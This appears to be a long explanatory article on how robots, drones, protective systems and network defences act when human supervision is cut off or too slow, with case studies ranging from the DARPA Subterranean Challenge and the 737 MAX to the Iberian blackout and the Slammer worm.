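Argo floats avoid the problem with much simpler equipment. They have no propulsion and drift with the ocean currents, usually about 1,000 metres down. Every ten days or so, a typical float sinks to 2,000 metres and then rises to the surface, measuring temperature and salinity on the way. It sends the results by satellite and sinks again. In polar seas, it could hit sea ice on the way up and break its antenna.

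Many polar floats therefore follow a single temperature rule. Seawater freezes at a little below −1.8 °C, so near-freezing water just under the surface suggests ice above it. As the float rises, it measures the temperature between about 50 and 20 metres below the surface. If the median reading is below a set limit, commonly −1.79 °C, the float stops rising and goes back down. It stores the measurements and tries again on its next cycle.

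The rule can be wrong in two ways. If the water is very cold but free of ice, the float misses a chance to surface, which only delays its report. If ice has drifted over warmer water, the float may hit it. Operators can set the limit to make collisions less likely, but this causes more delays. They also can't track the float under the ice, so they have to estimate its path from where it went down and where it next surfaces.

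The rule is hardly more complicated than a thermostat's, but it is enough because the float doesn't have to go anywhere. It can nearly always fall back on drifting at depth, for months if necessary, until the sea ice melts. Ran, by contrast, had to find its way out within the 36 hours that its battery lasted.

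## What do robots do when the radio link fails?

On 20 October 2011 a small tracked robot called Quince climbed to the fifth floor of a reactor building at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese nuclear plant that a tsunami had wrecked in March. It was measuring radiation where workers could not safely go. Its operators steered it through a cable because the thick concrete walls blocked radio signals. On the way back the cable failed, and Quince stopped on the third floor. It couldn't find its own way out, so the plant's owner left it there.

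Quince did no harm by standing still, which would normally count as a fallback state, but it had stopped where its operators could no longer reach it. A fallback state is meant to let a robot wait for help, as a parked Mars rover waits for new instructions at the next contact. Like an underwater robot beneath an ice shelf, a robot in a mine or a damaged building may have to travel some distance alone before it can safely wait.

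### Why links fail

Rock and reinforced concrete absorb radio waves, and the high frequencies that carry video bend poorly around corners. A robot may have a good signal in a straight tunnel and lose it just after a turn. Video usually fails first because it needs the most data, so an operator may still be able to send commands but not see their effects.

Jamming can cut a drone's radio link even in the open. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so that its receiver can't pick out the operator's signal. A jammer closer to the drone than the operator has an advantage, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the noise reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the commands. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have responded with drones controlled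 through a trailing optical fibre, which a radio jammer cannot affect.

Poor communication is only one reason robots fail at disaster sites. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy reviewed ten sets of field records in *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005) and found that ground robots ran for only 6 to 20 hours, on average, between failures. Common problems included limited radio range, too little capacity for video, unstable controls and machines built for too narrow a range of conditions. If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot that averages 6 hours between failures has about a 15 per cent chance of failing during a one-hour mission. With four such robots, the chance that at least one fails in that hour is almost half.

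Operators also make mistakes. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which human operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. A better link would therefore prevent some failures but give operators more opportunities to cause others.

### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a three-year, $82 million competition called the Subterranean Challenge that tested how well robots could cope with poor links. DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) describes the intended situation, in which a small team is about to enter a collapsed mine, a damaged underground station or a cave and needs to know what is inside.

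Eight teams brought robots to the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, held in a huge cavern in Kentucky in September 2021. The course combined tunnels, an imitation underground station and a cave, with smoke, stairs and barriers that closed passages behind a robot. Under the rules described in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022), each team had one hour to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, mobile phones and heated mannequins that represented survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres. Only one person, the human supervisor, could communicate with the robots on the course, and no team member could go in to help them, according to DARPA's *SubT QA*.

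CERBERUS, an international team of universities and companies, tied at 23 points with CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency. CERBERUS won because it reported its last object with more than a minute left, while CSIRO Data61 reported its last with less than 30 seconds left. DARPA (2021) lists MARBLE third with 18 points and Explorer fourth with 17. Two teams scored only 2 points.

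The best robots in the contest found just over half of the objects. The order of the leading teams is weak evidence about whose method was best, because DARPA ranked them on a single run, as set out in its *Operations Guide Finals*. The detailed accounts of what each robot did are more useful than the scores.

### Relays

Teams tried to extend the radio network as their robots advanced. CERBERUS parked a wheeled robot at the junction of the three sections to act as a relay, connected to the base by a fibre up to 300 metres long. Two of its four-legged robots also carried small battery-powered relays to drop along the way. Each relay passes messages to the next, so a signal can get around corners that would block a direct link.

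CERBERUS had eight of these small relays but dropped only three. Tranzatto and colleagues say this was because the robots were reliable enough to explore without a link and the supervisor, who had to decide where each relay should go, was too busy. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*, report that CSIRO Data61 had written software to drop relays automatically when the signal weakened. The team didn't use it in the competition because a badly placed relay could have blocked a narrow tunnel. Explorer automated relay drops at earlier events, using signal strength and line of sight.

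Someone also has to notice when a relay network is failing. In its first practice run, CSIRO Data61 lost contact with a robot early on and discovered only afterwards that one of the radios at its base was faulty.

### Exploring alone and coming back

Each CERBERUS walking robot followed one of two rules when it lost contact. Normally it kept sending short test messages to the base, and if several in a row failed, it walked back along its own path until it regained contact. But the supervisor could instead give it a set time to explore alone before it had to head back. In the final, these time budgets ranged from 5 to 13 minutes. The return could take as long as the outward trip, so the supervisor might hear nothing from a robot for as long as 26 minutes.

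That wait was much longer than the round-trip delay to Mars often is, even though the robot was only a short walk away. It also meant that nobody could supervise urgent actions live, since a robot can fall over in a second.

CERBERUS tried both rules during practice. On the first day it let one robot go out of range and scored 7. On the second day it kept every robot in range, covered less new ground and scored 6. DARPA had rearranged the course overnight, so the difference in score means little. For the final, the team chose to let robots go out of range, but only on short trips, so that its supervisor could collect their finds and redirect them several times within the hour.

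CSIRO Data61's robots could also exchange data when they met. Each robot combined the others' maps with its own, so it could continue down a passage that another had seen but not explored. Their software shared out the work by auction, and the robot that could do a job most efficiently usually won it. One of the jobs was to return towards the base until all stored data had been uploaded. If two robots held the same data, whichever was closer could take it back for both.

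This exchange of data was very valuable in the final. A four-legged robot called Bingo went into the cave, quickly lost contact, and fell after 22 minutes. Another, Bluey, also out of contact, climbed the stairs to the station platform, went down the other side, and came within radio range of Bingo. About half an hour into the run, Bluey reconnected with the base and delivered part of Bingo's data along with its own. It fell ten minutes later. The supervisor then drove a tracked robot, Bear, deep into the cave until it picked up Bluey's signal. The team scored its last point this way, with 25 seconds left.

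By then, all but one of CSIRO Data61's robots had stopped. The team still tied for the top score because a robot's finds could be kept even if the robot was lost. When Ran was lost, by contrast, all the data from its last dive was lost too.

### What did the supervisor still do?

CERBERUS's robots did most of their walking and route-finding without help. The supervisor decided which section each should search, how long it could be away, and when to move it somewhere more promising. CSIRO Data61's supervisor did much the same by marking areas as more or less important. In both practice runs, a four-legged robot slipped on the same railway tracks, so the supervisor gave that area a low priority in the final, and the robot Bluey avoided the tracks and got through.

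Such instructions still work after contact is lost. Bingo spent 73 per cent of its run on tasks in areas the supervisor had prioritised, although it was out of range for much of that time. The supervisor steered the two four-legged robots by joystick for less than 2 per cent of their runs. He steered the two tracked robots for 12.5 and 16.7 per cent of theirs, partly because he took over one of them, Bear, in the last few minutes to save time.

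The supervisor also had to confirm every find. DARPA accepted only 45 reports from each team, so each wrong report wasted one of them. CSIRO Data61's robots sent their supervisor 203 possible finds, of which 174 were false. At that rate, if software had forwarded the first 45 without review, only six or seven would have been correct. This estimate slightly understates how accurate the software could have been alone, because the team had deliberately set it to report doubtful cases for a person to check. Without that person, the team would have required stronger evidence and missed more objects.

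This checking used up much of the supervisor's time. CERBERUS had set its gas detector to respond at half the concentration DARPA specified, and one robot sent 30 gas reports in five minutes. The supervisor had to work through them while directing the other robots, and scored nothing between the 15th and 33rd minutes, almost a third of the run. The radio link was working during this gap, and the badly chosen detector setting contributed to it.

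Operators were sometimes wrong to overrule the robots. In an earlier trial in natural caves, CSIRO Data61's tracked robots rolled over several times. Kottege and colleagues found that most of these accidents happened when an operator took control and forced a robot to go where its own software would not take it. They concluded that the software was better than a remote operator at crossing rough ground, but still needed human help to decide where to go next. A robot can measure the slope in front of it better than someone watching delayed video, but it may not recognise that a small doorway matters more than a large empty hall.

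### Two robots in the same trap

The strongest evidence for keeping robots in radio contact came from two CERBERUS robots that met the same kind of obstacle. One of DARPA's barriers blocked the first, ANYmal 1. After the robot failed to move for a set time, its software began to retrace its route, but the barrier blocked that too. Only the supervisor could cancel the retracing, and the robot was out of range. He didn't realise the robot was still working, so it remained stuck for the rest of the hour.

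ANYmal 4 got stuck in a similar way but was still in contact. The supervisor cancelled the command and sent it to explore elsewhere.

A small software change would probably have solved ANYmal 1's problem without a better radio link. The team had left a decision to a person when the robot had no way to reach one. CSIRO Data61 had planned for blocked paths differently. If one of its robots repeatedly failed to get from one point to another, it removed that connection from its map and looked for another way. If it had already travelled the connection successfully, it kept it as a less preferred route, because wrongly ruling out the only way home could strand the robot. The method was sometimes slow, but it didn't depend on a signal from the base.

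### When nobody could intervene

DARPA also ran a virtual contest, where teams submitted software to control simulated robots. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), a paper about the drones of the Czech-led team CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, reports that people could not intervene during these runs. DARPA's programme manager had said the same about an earlier virtual round, according to Space Daily's *Teams Complete SubT Challenge Virtual Tunnel Circuit*.

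A team called Dynamo won with 223 points. This can't be compared directly with 23 in the physical contest, because the virtual teams ran three times in each of eight simulated worlds. But four teams entered both contests, and their positions were very different:

| Team | Physical contest (8 teams) | Virtual contest (9 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| MARBLE | 3rd, 18 points | 7th, 30 points |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 6th, 7 points | 2nd, 215 points |
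| Coordinated Robotics | Joint 7th, 2 points | 3rd, 212 points |
| Robotika | Joint 7th, 2 points | 5th, 135 points |

Software that searched well without a person was not enough to do well in a real tunnel. The teams may have put very different amounts of effort into the two contests, and four teams are too few to show a general pattern. But simulated robots don't burn out their motors or suck in debris, as some of CSIRO Data61's real robots had done, so a good virtual score is weak evidence of how well a machine will survive.

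Robinson and colleagues made a fairer comparison by sending the same kinds of robot on 16 outdoor search missions, some with an operator and some without. The teams with an operator found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety problems, though they were slower to respond to information from the robots. In routine conditions, teams with and without an operator did about equally well. Several of the researchers had helped to build CSIRO Data61's system, which they designed for use with an operator, so robots designed to work alone might have done better. But the result fits the final, where the supervisor mattered most when something unusual happened. It supports letting robots work alone for short periods and then report back.

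DARPA's later Triage Challenge requires robots to find casualties and assess their injuries. The *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), issued in June for the third event, add the task of judging which casualties to evacuate first. Such a robot can't stay away as long as one looking for backpacks. Someone who is bleeding badly may die within minutes, so a report that arrives after a 13-minute search and an equally long walk back could be useless. A mistake would also do much more harm than a wasted report, so it is more important for a medic to check the robot's assessment.

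### Rules for a lost link

A drone that loses its link may be flying over people or near other aircraft, so aviation authorities want its behaviour to be predictable. EU Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of small drone to have a reliable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others. After losing the link, many consumer drones climb to a height the pilot has set, fly straight back to the take-off point and land. Crews of larger unmanned aircraft in the United States plan a lost-link route in advance, and the aircraft can broadcast the code 7400 so that air traffic controllers know it is following that plan.

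A fixed plan can be wrong for the drone's situation. A drone under a bridge may hit the bridge if it climbs, and one that returns at 30 metres may hit a 40-metre crane. If a jammer also blocks satellite navigation, the drone may be unable to find its way home. More flexible software could avoid some of these accidents, but controllers would have more trouble keeping other aircraft out of the drone's way. Over a city, a plan that everybody knows is probably safer than one that the drone works out for itself.

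The US military applied similar reasoning to weapons in the original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09. It required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications were degraded or lost. The weapons could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already chosen. Under this rule, a drone that loses its link to jamming in the last few hundred metres can continue towards the vehicle its operator picked, but it may not look for another.

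A lost link changes less for autonomous weapons. A weapon that is within its limits can continue the engagement, because commanders have already given it permission to work alone. If it is about to exceed those limits, it has to end the engagement, because it cannot get more input from its operator.

Under the drone rules, the 2012 directive and CERBERUS's time budgets, losing contact gives a machine no new authority. The machine may have to do less, such as giving up its mission, or it may carry out a plan that people approved earlier. This is sensible because a broken link is not evidence that a riskier action has become a good idea. If losing contact did widen a machine's authority, an enemy with a jammer could also trigger those powers at will.

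The Soviet Union reportedly built at least one exception, a system called Perimeter. According to accounts published since the Cold War, it could pass authority to launch nuclear missiles to a small crew in a bunker under conditions that included signs of a nuclear attack and loss of contact with the leadership. The authority still reportedly passed to people, and Soviet leaders had arranged the transfer in advance.

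The principle doesn't limit how much people authorise beforehand. An army that keeps losing drones to jamming has a strong reason to approve more targets, larger areas and longer flights before take-off, and the designers of software agents for disconnected networks have a similar incentive. ANYmal 1 shows that too little authority can also be a problem, since it was not allowed to cancel a command that had become pointless. It lacked permission to try another path in the same tunnel, which would be a small and easily described addition to its action set, whereas permission to choose new targets would be large and hard to describe.

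## Which protective machines act faster than people can?

Protective machines usually have a working link to the people responsible for them, but live supervision is too slow because the event time (E) is shorter than the time a person needs to decide (H). For example, a short circuit can wreck a transformer before an operator finishes reading the alarm.

The four machines in this table do very different jobs, but their designs have a lot in common:

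| Machine | Trigger | Action | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay on a power line | Current, voltage or frequency beyond a set limit | Opens a circuit breaker | About a tenth of a second for a short circuit on a major line |
| Reactor shutdown system | A reading such as neutron level, pressure or coolant flow beyond a set limit | Puts control rods into the core | A few seconds |
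| Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 fighter | The predicted escape path comes too close to the ground | Rolls the aircraft level and pulls up | Starts in a fraction of a second and takes several seconds |
| US market-wide trading halt | Share prices fall 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close | Stops trading | Seconds at most |

### Relays and reactors

A short circuit on a high-voltage line draws many times the normal current. A protection relay measures the current and opens a circuit breaker to cut off the damaged section. Relays farther away often detect the same fault, but wait a few tenths of a second and act only if the nearest one has failed. This limits how many customers lose power.

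A reactor shutdown system stops the chain reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. The system cuts the current to the magnets and the rods fall in under their own weight, so a power cut has the same effect. To prevent one faulty sensor from shutting down the plant, designers typically install three or four sets of sensors and require two to agree. If each of three sensors has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least two false alarms at once is about 0.03 per cent. If one sensor stops working, the other sensors can still trigger a shutdown.

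A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel, at first with about 6 per cent of the reactor's full power. Nuclear regulators therefore also have rules about how soon operators must be able to act. At Fukushima Daiichi, the running reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck in 2011, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and the fuel melted.

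### Pulling up an F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, for example after passing out in a hard turn or losing track of which way is up. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up immediately and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over only when almost no margin is left, because its designers put doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing every collision. Pilots can override it, according to Defence Blog.

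Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, describes a student whose F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet. An instructor radioed the student to pull up, but the student had passed out and could not respond. The aircraft's software began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. An aircraft heading straight down at that speed covers 8,760 feet in about eight seconds. The episode took just under 30 seconds from loss of control to recovery.

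The system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. A single flight could explain the difference, so one count may be newer. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to this kind of crash and claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of them. That percentage is hard to confirm from a dozen saves, but they are good evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has hardly any other way to survive.

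### Stopping the market

Unlike the other three, trading halts are meant to give people time to think. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, trading stops across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 or 13 per cent below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. A halt therefore adds at least 15 minutes to E.

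Circuit breakers halted US markets four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchanges reviewed these halts in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The World Federation of Exchanges also studied them and found that share returns stabilised on average, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022). But the federation represents the exchanges, and four halts within a month are a small sample.

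China's version worked much worse in January 2016. It paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The limits were so close together that, after a pause, traders had a strong reason to sell before the second limit locked them in. The authorities suspended the system after four trading days.

### When is a false alarm worth the risk?

All four machines use a small number of inputs and have only one or two actions available. For each, designers could identify an action that is nearly always safe, such as disconnecting the line or climbing away from the ground. The machine only has to detect that a limit is near, without understanding the situation. People set the limits in advance and can review them when nothing urgent is happening. In 2022, for example, the New York Stock Exchange proposed to the SEC that exchanges should test the trading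 halts regularly and submit an analysis with recommendations after each real one. The proposal also explained how options markets had removed the delay in their response to halt messages that occurred in March 2020.

A safe direction is valuable because it makes false alarms cheap. Suppose that a false trip costs F, a missed danger costs M, and a correct decision costs nothing. If the probability of danger is p, tripping has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and waiting has an expected cost of pM. Tripping is cheaper when

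p > F / (F + M)

If F is 1 and M is 99, the machine should trip whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. Close to that threshold, about 99 trips in 100 will be false. The machine would still be set correctly, though someone who saw only the false trips might conclude that it was faulty.

### When should the machine decide?

This rule gives the right moment to act but doesn't settle whether a person or a machine should decide. Inagaki's model of engine failure during take-off addresses this question by giving control to the automation when the crew can't respond in time. During the take-off run, a crew can stop safely only if it begins to do so by a speed called V1. If an engine fails after that, the crew should normally continue, because the aircraft can climb on its remaining power but can't stop before the end of the runway. Near V1, the crew has very little time to decide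 whether a warning of engine failure is genuine. At 150 knots, the aircraft covers about 77 metres of runway each second.

Inagaki showed that neither the pilot nor the automation should always have authority. Well below V1, the pilot should decide, because there is time to check the warning. Just before V1, if the pilot might hesitate, the automation should decide, even if the pilot would make the better decision with more time. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

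Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, applied similar reasoning to cars. In their example, the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver behind doesn't react. A computer could sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. For the warning,

P(accident avoided) = P(danger detected) × P(driver's inaction detected) × P(driver responds to the warning)

Automatic braking removes the last of the three probabilities from the calculation. With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, the warning would prevent 75 per cent of accidents and automatic braking would prevent 94 per cent.

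False alarms are as common with automatic braking as with warnings, but they do more harm, because a car that stops suddenly on a clear road may be hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the computer could make fewer mistakes if it waited for more information. However, a late warning gives the driver less time to respond. A machine that acts by itself has an advantage over an alarm because it can wait longer, as Auto GCAS does.

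### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a protective function, MCAS, that seemed to follow the same pattern. It measured the angle at which air met the aircraft. Too steep an angle can make the wings lose lift, so when the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had relied on a single angle sensor, an improperly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The pilots repeatedly brought the nose up, and each time MCAS responded to the same false reading by pushing it back down. Five months later, a similar malfunction caused a crash in Ethiopia that killed all 157 people on board and led to the fleet's grounding, according to HeraldNet's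 *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

Pushing the nose down is the right response when an aircraft is close to stalling, but near the ground it can destroy an aircraft that isn't. F was therefore about as large as M, but Boeing's designers had assumed the crew could handle a false activation. They followed official guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, and they had not considered repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Their low estimate of F thus depended on an optimistic estimate of H. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) explains that Indonesian investigators identified nine contributing factors, so the design was not the only cause.

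Before regulators began allowing the 737 MAX to fly again in late 2020, Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors and stay off if they disagreed. It also limited the function to one activation per event and made sure pilots could always overpower it. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, as comparing three often does, so the new design works only because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS.

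### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's summary of the findings, *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

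Grid voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between parts of the grid without doing useful work. Equipment can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power or raise it by producing reactive power. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that a heavily loaded power line absorbs reactive power, whereas a lightly loaded one can produce it.

In the half-hour before the collapse, the grid went through two periods of oscillation. Operators calmed them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, among other measures, but this raised the voltage because the lines carried less power. This was the first response with a harmful side effect, and it came from people correctly following a protocol agreed between the French and Spanish operators. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also notes that these predefined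 steps made the voltage problem worse.

The voltage was still within limits at 12:32. Then it rose quickly:

1. From 12:32:00, large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). They absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less of it.
2. At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, along with plants that were producing 355 MW.
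3. At 12:33:16, the grid lost another 727 MW near Badajoz, and within about two seconds it lost 928 MW more across several provinces.
4. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.
5. By 12:33:24, the last link to France had disconnected and the Iberian grid had collapsed.

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage at the remaining plants, so more of them disconnected.

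Spain's shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped. About 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and didn't have time, because only 20 seconds passed between the loss of the Granada transformer and the third group of disconnections. In France, about half of these coils can connect automatically.

### How reflexes combine

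A relay that disconnects a solar plant at high voltage protects the plant's equipment, but a setting that suits the plant's owner can be far too sensitive for everyone else. A false trip loses the owner only some output, but it could also start a cascade of failures across the country's grid. Suppose again that F is 1 and M is 99, but that each false trip has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a blackout that costs 10,000. This adds 100 to F. (M stays at 99 if a plant in real danger would drop off the grid even without its relay.) The threshold therefore rises from 1 per cent to 101/200, or about 50 per cent.

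Whether a cascade dies out depends on k, the average number of further trips that each trip causes. If k is below 1, one initial trip leads to about 1/(1 − k) trips in total, which is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the cascade can continue until there is nothing left to disconnect. Testing relays one at a time can't reveal the value of k, because it depends on how heavily the lines are loaded, how close the voltage is to the limits and what the other plants do. But smaller incidents can provide a warning. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) found that high voltage had frequently disconnected plants and customers in Spain, and considered this a symptom of a wider problem with voltage control.

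In this blackout, many individual relays were set incorrectly. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some tripped at voltages the rules required them to tolerate, and some tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Bialek adds that voltages on the Spanish transmission network stayed below the 435-kilovolt limit until 12:33:18, by which time all three groups of plants had disconnected. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the third group had tripped.

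Automatic load shedding is a better example of a correct reflex that did harm. A falling grid frequency usually means there is too little generation, so load shedding disconnects some customers to restore the balance. It worked as designed in both countries, but it raised the voltage further, because the customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power and the lines that supplied them now carried less power. Bialek reports that the blackout would have happened even without load shedding. Other reflexes helped, such as the relays that opened the lines to France and kept the disturbance from spreading to the rest of Europe.

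### What the panel recommended

Part of the panel's remedy is more automation to push the voltage back towards normal. Power Magazine reports that the panel wants generators to adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, instead of keeping it in a fixed proportion to output. Plants still connected would then absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose, which would reduce k. The panel also recommended that shunt reactors switch on automatically.

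Other recommendations would give the grid more room for error. Spain should keep its main network between 380 and 420 kilovolts, because operating at up to 435 left almost no margin before plants disconnected. Grid operators should check relay settings and investigate unexpected trips even on days when nothing else goes wrong. Small solar installations should be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage. Emergency plans should cover fast changes in voltage as well as frequency, and load shedding should avoid disconnecting local networks that are supplying power to the grid.

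The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the technology already existed. EPRI (2025) notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of controlling voltage but had not used that capability. Portugal did use it, and had no voltage problems until the failure of Spain's grid caused its own to fail. According to Bialek, Spain began to authorise renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, so it is too early to know how many grid operators and plant owners will adopt.

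### When no direction is safe

Disconnecting a generator is nearly always safe for the generator, but a grid has no single action that is nearly always safe. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation but can do harm when the voltage is too high. A pilot near the ground has the same difficulty, because lowering the nose may prevent a stall but may also cause a crash.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the loss from tripping when it isn't, and M the loss from failing to trip when it is. When p is at the threshold for tripping, tripping and waiting have the same expected loss, FM/(F + M). If F is 1 and M is 99, that loss is 0.99, so a machine that can't tell whether the danger is real can trip anyway and lose very little. If F and M are both 99, the expected loss is 49.5, and changing the threshold can't reduce it. Reducing it requires better information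 about what is happening, which usually means more inputs and more complicated software, and therefore much more for people to check beforehand. Software that automatically blocks network attacks may face either situation, since disconnecting an infected laptop does little harm but disconnecting a hospital's patient records could do more harm than the attack.

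## Does network defence have to run without people?

Distance rarely stops security staff from supervising a company's network, but some attacks may be over before anyone has decided what to do.

### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. At that rate, the number would grow more than a hundredfold in a minute. The worm reached over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all.

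An earlier worm, Code Red, had to wait for a reply from each machine it contacted. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no reply, so an infected computer could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, each one sent about 4,000 a second. Slammer contained no instructions to steal or destroy anything, but its traffic overloaded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, and cash machines failed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it also disrupted data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington.

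Many administrators reacted quickly by human standards and, within an hour, blocked the port, or numbered channel, through which Slammer spread. This removed a lot of useless traffic but did nothing to limit the infection, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. The administrators were lucky that hardly anything important used that port. If Slammer had used the same port as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did.

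Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such fast worms must be automatic. That seems right once a worm is loose, and people were far too slow to stop Slammer in January 2003. But Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, and computers with the patch were immune, so people had had plenty of time to prevent the outbreak.

### How quickly must a defence react?

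Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, used simulations to work out how fast a defence would have to be. They based them on Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 2001. Suppose each infected machine tries r random addresses a second, and N machines are vulnerable. The internet had 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion, so each infected machine finds new victims at a rate of

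c = rN / 2^32

while most vulnerable machines are still uninfected. With 10 attempts a second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, that is one new victim about every 20 minutes.

One possible defence is a blacklist, which blocks all traffic from any machine known to be infected. If an infected machine infects c others per minute and the defence takes R minutes to block it, it infects about cR others first. The outbreak dies out if cR is below 1. A blacklist therefore has to react within about 20 minutes to stop a worm like Code Red, and simulations gave the same limit. Each machine with Slammer infected about seven others a minute, so a blacklist would have had to react within about nine seconds.

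A content filter blocks any packet that contains a known piece of the worm's code. It is much more effective because one description of the worm protects against every infected machine at once. Defenders had up to two hours to put a content filter in place against Code Red, but would have had only two minutes against a worm that made 1,000 attempts a second. Slammer made about four times as many attempts but had only about a fifth as many targets, so the limit would have been roughly the same. The defence would have had to detect the worm, describe it and send the description to every network in that time, which a team of people could not have done reliably at half past five on a Saturday morning.

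These limits apply if every network takes part. The researchers also simulated a defence run only by the 100 best-connected networks, which covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks. A worm that made 100 attempts a second still infected at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines, however fast the defence reacted. Automation can't make up for the paths it doesn't cover, and people have to do the slow work of persuading rival companies to cover them.

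### How fast are intruders now?

Most intruders break into one computer and then use it to reach others on the same network, rather than releasing a worm. CrowdStrike, an American security company, calls the time between the break-in and the move to a second computer "breakout time". CrowdStrike (2026) reports that it averaged 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

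CrowdStrike sells automated defences and can count only the intrusions it observes, so these figures should be treated with some caution. They also support a weaker conclusion than the company's advice that security teams must operate faster than the attacker. Someone who is on duty and watching can disconnect a computer in much less than 29 minutes. Supervising the response to an average intrusion therefore mainly requires paying for staff at night and on weekends, although a 27-second breakout is too fast for them to stop.

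Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then hand over their access to another group. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports data from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, showing that the median time before this handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is partly because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. The second group still has to do its damage afterwards, which may take much longer.

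The same investigations found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. In nearly half of all cases, the victim did not find the first evidence itself. A defence that can respond within a second does not help until the intrusion is detected.

### Which jobs are too fast for people?

| Task | Time available | Are people too slow? | Cost of a mistake |
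|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a flood of traffic | Seconds | Yes | Some genuine visitors can't connect for a while |
| Isolating a computer | From under a minute to about half an hour | Sometimes | Small for a laptop, possibly very large for a server |
| Revoking a user's access | Minutes | Often | The user has to prove who they are again |
| Patching | Often a day or two | Rarely, if staff and tests are ready | The patched program may stop working |
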